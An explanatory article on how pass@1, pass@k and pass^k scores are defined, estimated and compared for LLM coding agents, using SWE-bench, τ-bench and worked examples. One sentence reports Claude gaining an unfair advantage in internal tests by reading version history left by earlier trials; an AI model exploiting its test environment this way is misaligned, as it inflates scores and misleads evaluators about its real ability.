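# Pass@k versus all-trials-pass scores for LLM coding agents

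## What is measured when a coding agent repeats the same task?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read, edit and run code until it submits a result. The same agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail to fix it on the next. Researchers evaluating an agent therefore often give it each task several times, and they then need a way to combine the passes and fails into a score.

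Three scores are in common use, all calculated from a record of which attempts passed. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the average chance that all k attempts succeed.

### One bug report, from issue to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, as an example of a good test for coding agents. A user reported that SymPy's `kernS` function crashed when it received the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report was a few lines long and gave the input and an error message about a variable that the code had used before giving it a value.

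The task comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with one scoring rule. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where many programmers store code and discuss its faults. Developers who fix a bug there often submit new tests along with the fix. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 submissions from 12 Python projects and kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any submission in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

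For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. The average issue is 195 words long. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right lines to change, because the average codebase has about 438,000 lines and the human developers' fix changed about 33 of them on average.

A language model can't open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), supplies the tools, the instructions and the limits on time and length. In a trial on the `kernS` bug, the harness might first send the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model might reply with a command to open the file that contains `kernS`, which the harness executes before adding the file's contents to the conversation. The model then sends a command to run the crashing line, gets the error, proposes an edit, runs the line again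 and submits.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, depending on the scaffold. A GPT-4 pass rate is therefore of little use unless the scaffold is named.

The grader marks the result as a pass or a fail. Here it is a set of tests that the agent never sees. One checks that `kernS`, applied to the text in the report, returns 2x/(x−1); it failed before the human fix and passed afterwards. Others check that existing behaviour still works. The submission passes only if every test passes, so a near miss counts as a fail. Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss in Sphinx, a documentation generator. The model edited the correct function, but its version behaved as though a certain setting were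 always on, so it failed a test with the setting off.

The tests that grade each trial can also be wrong. One SWE-bench task asked for a fix in the scikit-learn library, but its hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had developers screen the tasks for faults of this kind and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which much of the repeated-trial evidence uses. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company has since dropped that set. The company then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had been recommending, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In one, the prompt showed a single leading space but the hidden tests required two. Other tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

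A "pass" means that the grader accepted the result, which usually but not always means the code is correct. Repeating the task doesn't fix grading errors, because a test that rejects correct answers on the first attempt will also reject them on the tenth.

### What counts as a fresh attempt

A trial is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the prompt to the graded result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word this way, as does the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running such tests. Other sources call it a "rollout" or "run". An agent that runs its own checks, finds an error and edits the code again is still in its first trial. The second trial begins when someone resets the agent and its environment and sends the original prompt again.

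Resetting between trials means restoring the codebase to its starting state, deleting any files the agent created and clearing the conversation. The issue text, tests, model and its settings, harness and computing resources stay the same.

A coding agent's score on repeated trials depends partly on the test environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. An agent with that information is no longer repeating the same task. Sharing a machine can also lower scores. If several trials fail because the same machine ran short of memory, they are closer to one observation than to several. The resources given to the agent matter too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks done at the command line, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its most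 and least generous resource settings.

Once the tester has fixed all of this, most of the remaining variation comes from differences in the text the model generates, and some remains even when random sampling is supposed to be off. The tester can then define the task success probability, p, as the chance that a given agent passes a given task on one trial.

This number depends on both the agent and the task, and it can differ greatly between tasks for the same agent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three short Python problems with the probability, p, that a single answer from the Codex model would pass the tests. The value of p was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

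### Reading the scores off a table

A tester can't observe p directly, only whether each trial passes or fails. The invented table below shows these results, with a row for each task and a column for each trial.

| Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| C | fail | pass | pass | 2 of 3 |
| D | pass | fail | fail | 1 of 3 |
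| E | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 3 |

The last column gives c passes out of n trials. The natural estimate of p for each task is c/n, which is 2/3 for task C and 1/3 for task D.

With three trials and k set to three, all three scores come from plain counting. There are 9 passes in 15 cells, so pass@1 is 60%. Four of the five tasks have at least one pass, so pass@3 is 80%. Two of the five have nothing but passes, so pass^3 is 40%. (When there are more trials than k, the counting has to run over every possible group of k trials, which takes a formula.)

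The scores range from 40% to 80% only because of tasks C and D, which are mixed tasks that the agent passes on some trials and fails on others. Tasks A and B count as solved under all three scores, and task E counts as unsolved. An agent with no mixed tasks would get the same result on all three scores.

The column totals don't show this. Each column contains exactly three passes, so a tester who ran the benchmark once would report 60% whichever trial it was, and wouldn't know that the third pass came from D in one trial and from C in the others. Something similar happened in one of the early repeated tests of a coding agent. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4, all scoring between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved about 54 tasks in a typical run, but 98 tasks (32.67%) at least once across all six.

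Bjarnason and colleagues observe that researchers usually run the agent once per task and report the outcome as pass@1. A single run per task gives a legitimate but noisy estimate of pass@1, and no information about pass@k or all-trials-pass scores for more than one run. They ran each configuration they tested ten times on each of 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a single coding task, with 52 runs for each pairing it compares, and grades the finished product on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail.

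A few trials are weak evidence about p. Three trials can only produce estimates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. On a problem like the second Codex example, where the true p is 0.17, the agent would fail all three trials about 57% of the time, and the results would then look the same as those for a task it can never do. A long series of fails is more informative, though not necessarily about the agent. Anthropic advises that, with today's strongest models, zero passes in a hundred trials most often means the task is broken.

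### Where the two scores came from

Pass@k grew out of program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description in ordinary English, into C++ programs. A translation model proposed many versions of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, which were compiled and tested one at a time, starting with the most likely. The paper measured "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B tries. The success rate was 25.6% when the system used only the most likely translation and 44.7% when it was allowed 100 tries.

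In the work by Kulal's group, the tries were steps in a search, not repeats of one another, and the system had to settle on a single final program, which was then run on further tests the system had not seen. Chen and colleagues credited the measure to Kulal's group, called it pass@k, and relaxed it by counting a problem as solved if any of several independent samples passed the tests. On 164 short problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Because the samples were short functions and the tests ran automatically, drawing a hundred and keeping a good one was a realistic way to use the model, at least for someone who already had the tests.

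Pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if all k trials succeed, comes from research on customer service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it because a customer who receives the wrong refund is not helped if another attempt would have succeeded. The benchmark tests agents that handle returns, exchanges and flight changes. A second language model plays the customer from a written brief, and the grader compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct outcome. Every trial of a task uses the same brief and starting database, but the wording of the conversation varies.

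The first results were poor. OpenAI's gpt-4o, the best of the twelve models tested, passed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single trial and fewer than 25% on all eight of eight trials. These models date from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. If gpt-4o had had the same 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them on all eight trials. The actual figure was far higher, so gpt-4o was close to dependable on a fair number of the tasks and erratic on many of the rest.

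Either situation can apply to coding agents. Code is unusually easy to check by machine, so a developer with good tests can let an agent make five attempts and keep one that works. Pass@k describes that situation. But developers often don't have those tests. The `kernS` bug report came without a test, and the one that now grades agents on it exists only because a person had already fixed the bug. Someone who gives an agent a new bug and merges whatever comes back is in much the same position as the customer waiting for a refund.

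Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores for coding agents, and some newer work does. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate physical structures, with five trials per task. Over the same 85 attempts, Claude Opus 5, running in the OpenHands harness, scored 91.2% on pass@3 and 78.8% on pass^3.

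## How are pass@1, pass@k and pass^k calculated?

The agents in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* attempted each task five times, but the paper reports scores for groups of three trials. Calculating those scores from five trials requires some counting.

Suppose an agent passes a task on trials 1, 3 and 4 and fails on trials 2 and 5. It passed three of five trials, so its pass@1 for this task is 60%. To calculate pass@3 and pass^3, the tester looks at every possible group of three trials. There are ten: 123, 124, 125, 134, 135, 145, 234, 235, 245 and 345. Only 134 consists entirely of passes, so pass^3 is one in ten, or 10%. Every group has at least one pass, because the agent failed only twice, so pass@3 is 100%.

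The general formulas do the same counting without the list. As before, c is the number of passes in n trials, and k is the size of the group. The expression C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of different groups of k that n trials contain, so C(5, 3) is 10. (The capital C stands for "choose" and has nothing to do with the small c.)

| Score | Estimate for one task | With n = 5, c = 3, k = 3 |
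|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | c / n | 3/5 = 60% |
| pass@k | 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) | 1 − 0/10 = 100% |
| pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 1/10 = 10% |

C(c, k) counts the groups made up only of passes. There were n − c failures, so C(n−c, k) counts the groups made up only of failures, and every other group contains at least one pass. Each count is zero when there are fewer than k trials of that kind. The pass@k formula comes from Chen and colleagues and the pass^k formula from Yao and colleagues. A benchmark's score is the unweighted average of the per-task estimates.

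When k is 1, each group is a single trial and both formulas reduce to c/n. When k equals n, there is only one group, so the formulas match the plain counting of the previous section: pass@k is 1 if any trial passed, pass^k is 1 if every trial passed, and each is 0 otherwise. When k is larger than n, there are no groups to count, so the formulas are undefined.

Drawing trials one at a time without putting them back gives the same numbers. The chance of drawing three passes from the five trials is 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or 1/10. This method is also easier to compute. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so their published code multiplies a series of small fractions instead of computing such large numbers directly.

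The tester also has to decide whether to count crashed or unfinished trials as failures. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* counts a run that exhausts its budget without submitting anything as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox, also counts API errors and other system faults as failures. Dropping such runs instead can change the score a lot when n is small. If one of the two failures in the example was a crash and the tester drops it, three passes in four trials remain and pass^3 rises from 10% to 25%.

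### Why the estimates are right on average

Both formulas are unbiased if the trials are independent and the task success probability, p, is the same in every trial. Over many repetitions of the whole set of n trials, the estimates would average out to the true value, p^k for pass^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k for pass@k.

Before any trials are run, the chance that all three trials in a group will pass is p × p × p, or p³. This is true for each of the ten groups. The pass^3 estimate is the share of those groups in which every trial passes, so its expected value is the average of ten copies of p³, which is p³. The groups overlap, so their results aren't independent. This affects how uncertain the estimate is but not its expected value, because averaging expected values doesn't require independence.

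For pass@k, each group has a (1 − p)^k chance of being all failures. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives pass@k. Chen and colleagues derive this result algebraically by summing the formula over every possible value of c. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives the counting argument for both scores.

Running exactly k trials and checking whether any passed is also unbiased. Chen and colleagues object that the result can vary a lot from one set of trials to the next, because it rests on a single group of k trials. When k is 3, running five trials instead of three gives ten possible groups instead of one.

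An unbiased estimate can still look odd on a single task. If an agent passes three of five trials, its p seems to be about 0.6, and 0.6³ is 21.6%, but the formula gives a pass^3 of only 10%. It gives 40% for four passes and 100% for five. An agent whose p really is 0.6 will pass three times about 35% of the time, four times about 26% and five times about 8%. Multiplying each estimate by its chance and adding the results gives 21.6%, the true value.

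### Raising c/n to a power

A shortcut skips the counting and treats c/n as if it were p, which gives (c/n)^k for pass^k and 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for pass@k. The results can differ from those of the exact formulas. With three passes in five trials and k = 3, the shortcut gives 21.6% for pass^k and 93.6% for pass@k, while the exact formulas give 10% and 100%.

The blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the exact formula for pass@k but the shortcut, (c/n)^k, for pass^k. In its example of 70 passes in 100 trials, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 34.3% and the exact formula gives 33.9%, so the error is small. Many coding benchmarks can only run a handful of trials per task, which makes the error much larger.

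For example, an agent might have a p of 0.8 and run three trials, so n and k are both 3. The table shows each possible result, its probability, and the estimates calculated from it.

| Passes | Chance | Exact pass^3 | Shortcut pass^3 | Exact pass@3 | Shortcut pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0% | 3.7% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 100% | 96.3% |
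| 3 | 51.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **51.2%** | **62.9%** | **99.2%** | **94.9%** |

On average, the exact formulas give the true values, 51.2% for pass^3 and 99.2% for pass@3. The shortcut's average is almost 12 points too high for pass^3 and about 4 points too low for pass@3.

The errors go in opposite directions because the shortcut is equivalent to drawing trials *with* replacement. Chen and colleagues point this out for pass@k, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) do so for pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With five trials and three passes, there are 125 ordered ways to draw three trials with replacement, and 27 of them are all passes, which gives the shortcut's 21.6%. Only 60 of the 125 draws use three different trials, and 6 of those are all passes, which gives the correct 10%. The other 65 draws use some trial more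 than once. A repeated trial always has the same result, so these draws are more likely to be all passes or all fails than draws of three different trials. The extra all-pass draws raise pass^k, and the extra all-fail draws lower pass@k.

Errors in estimating p don't cancel in p^k, because its graph bends upwards. Estimates of 0.6 and 1.0 are equally far from a true p of 0.8, but their cubes average 0.608, while the cube of 0.8 is 0.512. The estimate of p^k is therefore too high on average. The graph of 1 − (1 − p)^k bends the other way, so its estimate is too low on average.

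The size of the shortcut's error also depends on n. Chen and colleagues found that the error for pass@k persists even when n is more than five times k, and that results can look better merely because there were more samples. For the agent with a p of 0.8, going from three trials to ten raises the shortcut's average pass@3 from 94.9% to 98.1% and lowers its average pass^3 from 62.9% to 54.9%. Two labs could therefore report different scores for the same agent only because they ran different numbers of trials.

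*One Success Isn't Reliability* nevertheless knowingly uses (c/n)^k, with 20 trials per task. It explains that the exact estimate is zero whenever an agent has fewer than k passes, so a task with 19 passes in 20 contributes nothing to pass^20. This is a drawback when looking at individual tasks, but it matters less in an average over many tasks, because tasks where the estimate is too high balance the zeros. Averaging doesn't remove the error in (c/n)^k, which overestimates pass^k on average. For an agent with a p of 0.95 on every task, the true pass^20 is 35.8%, but (c/n)^k would give 51.9% on average.

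The exact formulas give no answer when k is larger than n, so another method is needed. Tironi and colleagues assume that the values of p across a benchmark follow a Beta distribution or a mixture of several. A Beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Their method finds the shape that makes the observed counts of passes most likely, then calculates the average of p^k under it. For a single Beta distribution, that average is a product of k fractions: α/(α+β), (α+1)/(α+β+1), and so on.

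Tironi and colleagues tested the shortcut and the fitted curves on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded trials each. When they estimated pass^60 from 10 trials, the shortcut differed from the 80-trial value by an average of 12 percentage points, and the fitted curves by 5. They recommend the exact formulas when the number of trials, n, is at least k.

### Averaging over tasks too early

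Another error is to raise the whole benchmark's pass@1 to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu note that this generally gives a different quantity from pass^k. Pass^k has to be estimated for each task first, then averaged across tasks.

The five invented tasks in the previous section have a pass@1 of 60%, a pass^3 of 40% and a pass@3 of 80%. Calculating the other two scores from the pass@1 alone would give a pass^3 of 21.6% and a pass@3 of 93.6%.

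The error can be far larger on a real benchmark. The six runs in *SWE-agent* averaged 17.94%. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would have solved 69.5% of them at least once, more than twice the 32.67% that it did solve. Most of the tasks were beyond the agent, so repeated attempts at them didn't help.

Averaging too early makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high, the reverse of the shortcut's error. This happens because averaging treats all tasks as equally difficult. It hides the easy tasks, which an agent passes k times in a row, and the hard tasks, which it fails k times in a row.

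The notation may contribute to the mistake, because "pass^k" looks like an instruction to raise a pass rate to the power k. That is correct only for a single task whose pass probability p is known exactly.

### Counting test cases as trials

The formulas accept any two whole numbers, so they produce a score even when n and c count the wrong things. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a scoring program that set n to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and c to the number that passed.

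Their counterexample has two submissions, one that passes 4 of its 10 tests and one that passes 2 of its 5. Both fail under the usual rule that a submission must pass every test. If tests are counted as trials, the formula gives the first a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second a pass@5 of 100%. Both pass 40% of their tests, so the gap comes only from the number of tests. The correct value of n is 1 in both cases because each submission is a single trial, and calculating pass@5 requires at least 5 trials.

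Tests of one submission aren't separate attempts at the task, because they all run the same code and one wrong line can fail many of them. Many also check behaviour that the agent had no reason to change. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On one task, its submission passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but neither of the 2 tests for the bug it was meant to fix. Across the five tasks, the submissions passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but the agent resolved only one task.

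The paper measures the size of the error on 240 synthetic results, from eight trials of each combination of ten tasks and three agent profiles. A random number generator produced the results from an assumed skill level, and a trial counted as a success if at least 95% of its tests passed. The miscounted pass@5 scores were 0.975, 0.965 and 0.959. With trials counted properly, they fell to 0.125, 0 and 0. Two of the profiles are named "claude-code" and "codex", but no real agent was run, so the scores don't measure those products.

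Jiang and colleagues present the miscount as current practice in agent benchmarks, but the only faulty program they document is in CodeBench, their own evaluation framework. Their paper shows how badly the miscount can distort a score, though it gives no evidence about how common the miscount is.

### Comparing scores with different k

Pass@k can only rise as k grows, and pass^k can only fall. *SWE-agent* gives the full series for its six runs:

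| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 17.94% | 23.89% | 27.35% | 29.67% | 31.33% | 32.67% |

All six figures come from the same agent and the same runs. A rival with a pass@1 of 25% would be well ahead of this agent, even though this agent's developer could truthfully advertise a pass@5 of 31.33%. For the same reason, it is wrong to compare one agent's pass@3 with another's pass@5, or one agent's pass^3 with another's pass^8.

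A full series like this one also determines the pass^k scores. For any two trials, adding up the passes counts a double pass twice, while "at least one pass" counts it once. Pass^2 is therefore twice pass@1 minus pass@2, which here is 12.0%. The same reasoning extends to larger groups with alternating signs:

pass^6 = 6 × pass@1 − 15 × pass@2 + 20 × pass@3 − 15 × pass@4 + 6 × pass@5 − pass@6

Working from the whole numbers of tasks behind the rounded percentages, this comes to exactly 20 of the 300 tasks, or 6.7%. So of the 98 tasks that the agent solved at least once, it solved 20 every time. (Raising the average of 17.94% to the sixth power would have given 0.003%.)

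### One score under several names

Pass@1 has the most names of the three metrics. *SWE-agent* calls it "% Resolved", *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* calls it "function correctness", and *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "run-level pass rate".

The all-trials-pass score is usually read "pass hat k", but *Pass@k vs Pass^k* calls it "pass power k". *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* prints it as Pass³, which is easy to misread as Pass@3. Zhou and colleagues report a Perfect Stability Rate, the share of problems that a model solves on all five runs. This is pass^5 calculated by direct counting, with n and k both equal to 5. Their models wrote each program in a single reply and couldn't run or revise it, so the rates describe code generation rather than coding agents.

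Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an "optimistic bound" and pass^k a "pessimistic bound". Pass@1 does lie between them on any set of trials, but they don't limit what the agent could achieve with a different k. For example, pass@6 in the *SWE-agent* series is well above pass@2.

The most misleading name is probably "reliability@k", from Jiang and colleagues' *Beyond Pass@k*, because it sounds like an all-trials-pass score. The paper at one point describes it as the probability that "a single deliberate attempt succeeds", but calculates it with Chen and colleagues' formula for at least one success in k. The project page, Anote AI's *CodeBench* (2026), also calls reliability@k the correct way of applying pass@k.

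Under that formula, a task with one pass in eight trials scores 62.5% for k = 5. The synthetic profile with a reliability@5 of 0.125 must therefore have passed once on each of two tasks and never on the other eight. Its pass@1 is 2.5% (2 passes in 80 trials) and its pass^5 is zero. In the paper's live test, three agents built on real models scored 1.000, 0.988 and 0.793 on reliability@5. These are also pass@5 scores, so an agent can reach 1.000 while failing half of its eight trials on every task.

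*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging interfaces, defines a variant called pass_X@k as the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run comes from a different agent. To estimate it, the tester multiplies the agents' failure rates on the task and subtracts the result from 1. If one agent passes 3 of 5 trials and another passes 2 of 5, the estimate is 1 − 2/5 × 3/5, or 76%. The formula resembles the biased shortcut, but this estimate is unbiased because each failure rate comes from a separate set of trials.

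## Why can the scores rank the same agents differently?

Two invented agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always passes six of them and never passes the other four. Agent B has a 65% chance of passing each of the ten. These are their true scores:

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 65% |
| pass@3 | 60% | 95.7% |
| pass^3 | 60% | 27.5% |

Agent B leads on pass@1 and pass@3, but agent A leads on pass^3. More trials wouldn't change these rankings, because the table uses the exact p for every task and so contains no sampling error.

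The scores disagree because each one puts p through a different function before averaging over tasks. Pass@1 averages p itself, pass@k averages 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k averages p^k. For a single task and k = 3, the functions give:

| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 0% | 27.1% | 65.7% | 87.5% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 0% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 72.9% | 100% |

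Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 27.1 points to a task's pass@3 and 0.1 to its pass^3. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 reverses these two gains. Pass@1 gains 10 points in both cases. The gains reverse because pass^k is the counterpart of pass@k with successes and failures swapped, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

An agent can therefore score well on pass@k by having some chance of solving many tasks, but to score well on pass^k it must be nearly certain to solve some of them. An agent with only a 27% chance of solving each task per trial would score 61.1% on pass@3, beating agent A. It would need an 84.3% chance on each task to match A on pass^3.

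Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) express this difference as a set of weights in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (not to be confused with Jiang and colleagues' *Beyond Pass@k*). They define Cover@τ as the share of tasks on which p is at least a threshold τ. The plain average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is pass@1. Pass@k is a weighted average, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1), which are larger at low thresholds. The same calculation for pass^k gives weights of kτ^(k−1), which are larger at high thresholds. When k is 3, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.21 for pass@3 and above 0.79 for pass^3.

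Agent A covers six tasks at every threshold, so its pass@3 and pass^3 scores are the same. Agent B covers all ten tasks at thresholds up to 0.65 and none above that. It scores 95.7% on pass@3 and 27.5% on pass^3 because those are the shares of each score's weight that lie below 0.65.

Real agents can also rank differently on the two scores. The Thinkingbox paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 5 on pass@20 but behind it on pass^20.

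### An exact trade-off at two trials

When k is 2, the equation that gave *SWE-agent*'s pass^2 in the previous section connects the three scores:

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1

Agent A's scores, 60% and 60%, add up to twice 60%. Agent B's, 87.75% and 42.25%, add up to twice 65%. The equation holds for true scores like these. It also holds for estimates if the tester uses the unbiased formulas and the same trials for all three scores.

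If two agents have the same pass@1, the sum of pass@2 and pass^2 must also be the same for both. So unless the agents tie on both scores, the one with the higher pass@2 must have the lower pass^2.

Dragoi and colleagues describe two models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first scores higher on pass@2 (75% versus 50%), so, with equal pass@1, it must score lower on pass^2 (25% versus 50%).

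An agent's lead on pass@2 plus its lead on pass^2 equals twice its lead on pass@1. Agent B leads A by 5 points on pass@1 and by 27.75 on pass@2 but trails by 17.75 on pass^2, and 27.75 − 17.75 = 10. An agent that leads on pass@1 can therefore trail on pass@2 or pass^2, but not on both.

Bjarnason and colleagues interpret a large gap between pass@k and pass@1 as a sign that the agent could solve many tasks but needs several attempts. They interpret a large gap between pass@1 and pass^k as a sign that its success depends heavily on random choices. The equation also makes these two gaps equal at k = 2 (22.75 points each for agent B), so they can't provide separate evidence for the two interpretations. The gaps can differ when k is 3 or more.

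### The gap at three trials

Subtracting pass^3 from pass@3 also gives a simple result. For one task, pass@3 multiplies out to 3p − 3p² + p³. Taking away p³ leaves 3p − 3p², or 3p(1 − p). Over a whole benchmark:

pass@3 − pass^3 = 3 × the average of p(1 − p)

p(1 − p) measures how much an agent's results vary between trials of the same task. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The largest possible gap between the two scores is therefore 75 points, which occurs when the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. Agent A has no gap, while Agent B has a gap of 3 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.6825, or 68.25 points.

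The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is also the chance that three trials of the same task include both a pass and a failure, averaged over tasks. For a task with c passes in n trials, this chance can be estimated as 3c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)). With three passes in five trials, the estimate is 90%, which matches the difference between the pass@3 of 100% and the pass^3 of 10% in the previous section's example.

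An agent that fails every task every time has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't mean that an agent is good. The gap also doesn't show whether an agent usually passes or usually fails, since p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both a 20% and an 80% chance of passing a task.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)². This equals 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), or 1 minus four-thirds of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, so it contains the same information as that gap. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.09.

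In practice, Rabanser and colleagues replace p with the observed pass rate, so with few runs an agent looks more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.27 on average. They wanted such a score because accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and that reason also applies here.

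Variance can measure the split between those two kinds of failure exactly. If m is the agent's pass@1, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen task is m(1 − m). Milletarì and Kundu divide this into variance from chance within tasks, which is the average of p(1 − p), and variance from differences between tasks, which is the variance of p. Agent A's total is 0.24, all from differences between tasks, and agent B's is 0.2275, all from chance within tasks.

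So for a fixed pass@1, the more an agent's chances vary from task to task, the smaller the gap between its two scores. A proof in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this beyond three trials. It shows that the graph of 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k, the chance that k trials include both a pass and a fail, curves downwards for every k of 2 or more. Spreading out the values of p without changing their average therefore lowers the average chance of a mixed result.

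This also shows that pass@1 only loosely constrains the other scores. An agent with a pass@1 of 65% could have a pass@3 anywhere from 65% to 95.7%, and a pass^3 anywhere from 27.5% to 65%. Agent B, which has the same chance of passing every task, has the highest possible pass@3 and the lowest possible pass^3. An agent that always passes 65% of the tasks and never passes the rest would score 65% on both.

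### How one agent can lead on both scores

The strict trade-off at k = 2 doesn't carry over to k = 3. Two more invented agents, C and D, have the following chances on a benchmark of three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 71.9% | 34.4% |
| Agent D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% | 65.6% | 28.1% |

The agents have the same pass@1 and the same 37.5-point gap between pass@3 and pass^3, but agent C leads on both pass@3 and pass^3 by 6.25 points. Its certain task gives it a high pass^3, and three attempts raise its chance of solving each unlikely task from 25% to 58%. Agent D's two likely tasks gain less from extra attempts, and each has only a 42% chance of three passes in a row.

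Pass@3 is three times the average of p, minus three times the average of p², plus the average of p³. Pass^3 is the average of p³. Agents C and D have the same average of p (0.5) and the same average of p² (0.375), so they differ only in the average of p³. That term is added once in each score, so the agent with the higher value leads by the same amount on both.

A third score accounts for the points agent D seems to have lost. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a family of scores called G-Pass@k, which require at least a chosen share of k attempts to pass. Pass@k is the least strict of these and pass^k is the strictest. With three trials, the only score between them is the chance that at least two pass.

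Over three trials, the chances of at least one, at least two and at least three passes add up to the expected number of passes, which is three times pass@1. Agent C leads by 6.25 points on both "at least one" and "at least three", and agent D's 12.5-point lead on "at least two" exactly balances those leads. At k = 2 there is no middle score, so if two agents have the same pass@1, the agent that leads on one score must trail by the same amount on the other.

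An agent can even lead on pass@1 but trail on both pass@3 and pass^3. If agent D's chance of solving each of tasks 2 and 3 rises from 0.75 to 0.8, its pass@1 becomes 53.3%, ahead of agent C's 50%, but its pass@3 (66.1%) and pass^3 (34.1%) are still lower than C's.

Two agents can swap places at k = 3 if their gaps differ. Pass@3 equals pass^3 plus the gap, so an agent that leads on pass^3 will trail on pass@3 only if its rival's gap is larger by more than that lead. Agent A leads B by 32.5 points on pass^3, but B's gap is 68.25 points larger, so B leads on pass@3 by about 35.7 points. Agents C and D have equal gaps, so they can't swap places.

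The distances from pass@1 can now also indicate whether an agent usually passes or usually fails its undecided tasks. On a single task with pass probability p, the distance up to pass@3 is p(1 − p)(2 − p) and the distance down to pass^3 is p(1 − p)(1 + p). The upward distance is larger when p is below one half, and the downward distance is larger when p is above it. Agent C's pass@3 is 21.9 points above its pass@1 and its pass^3 is 15.6 points below, because it usually fails its undecided tasks. The distances are reversed for Agent D, which usually passes its undecided tasks.

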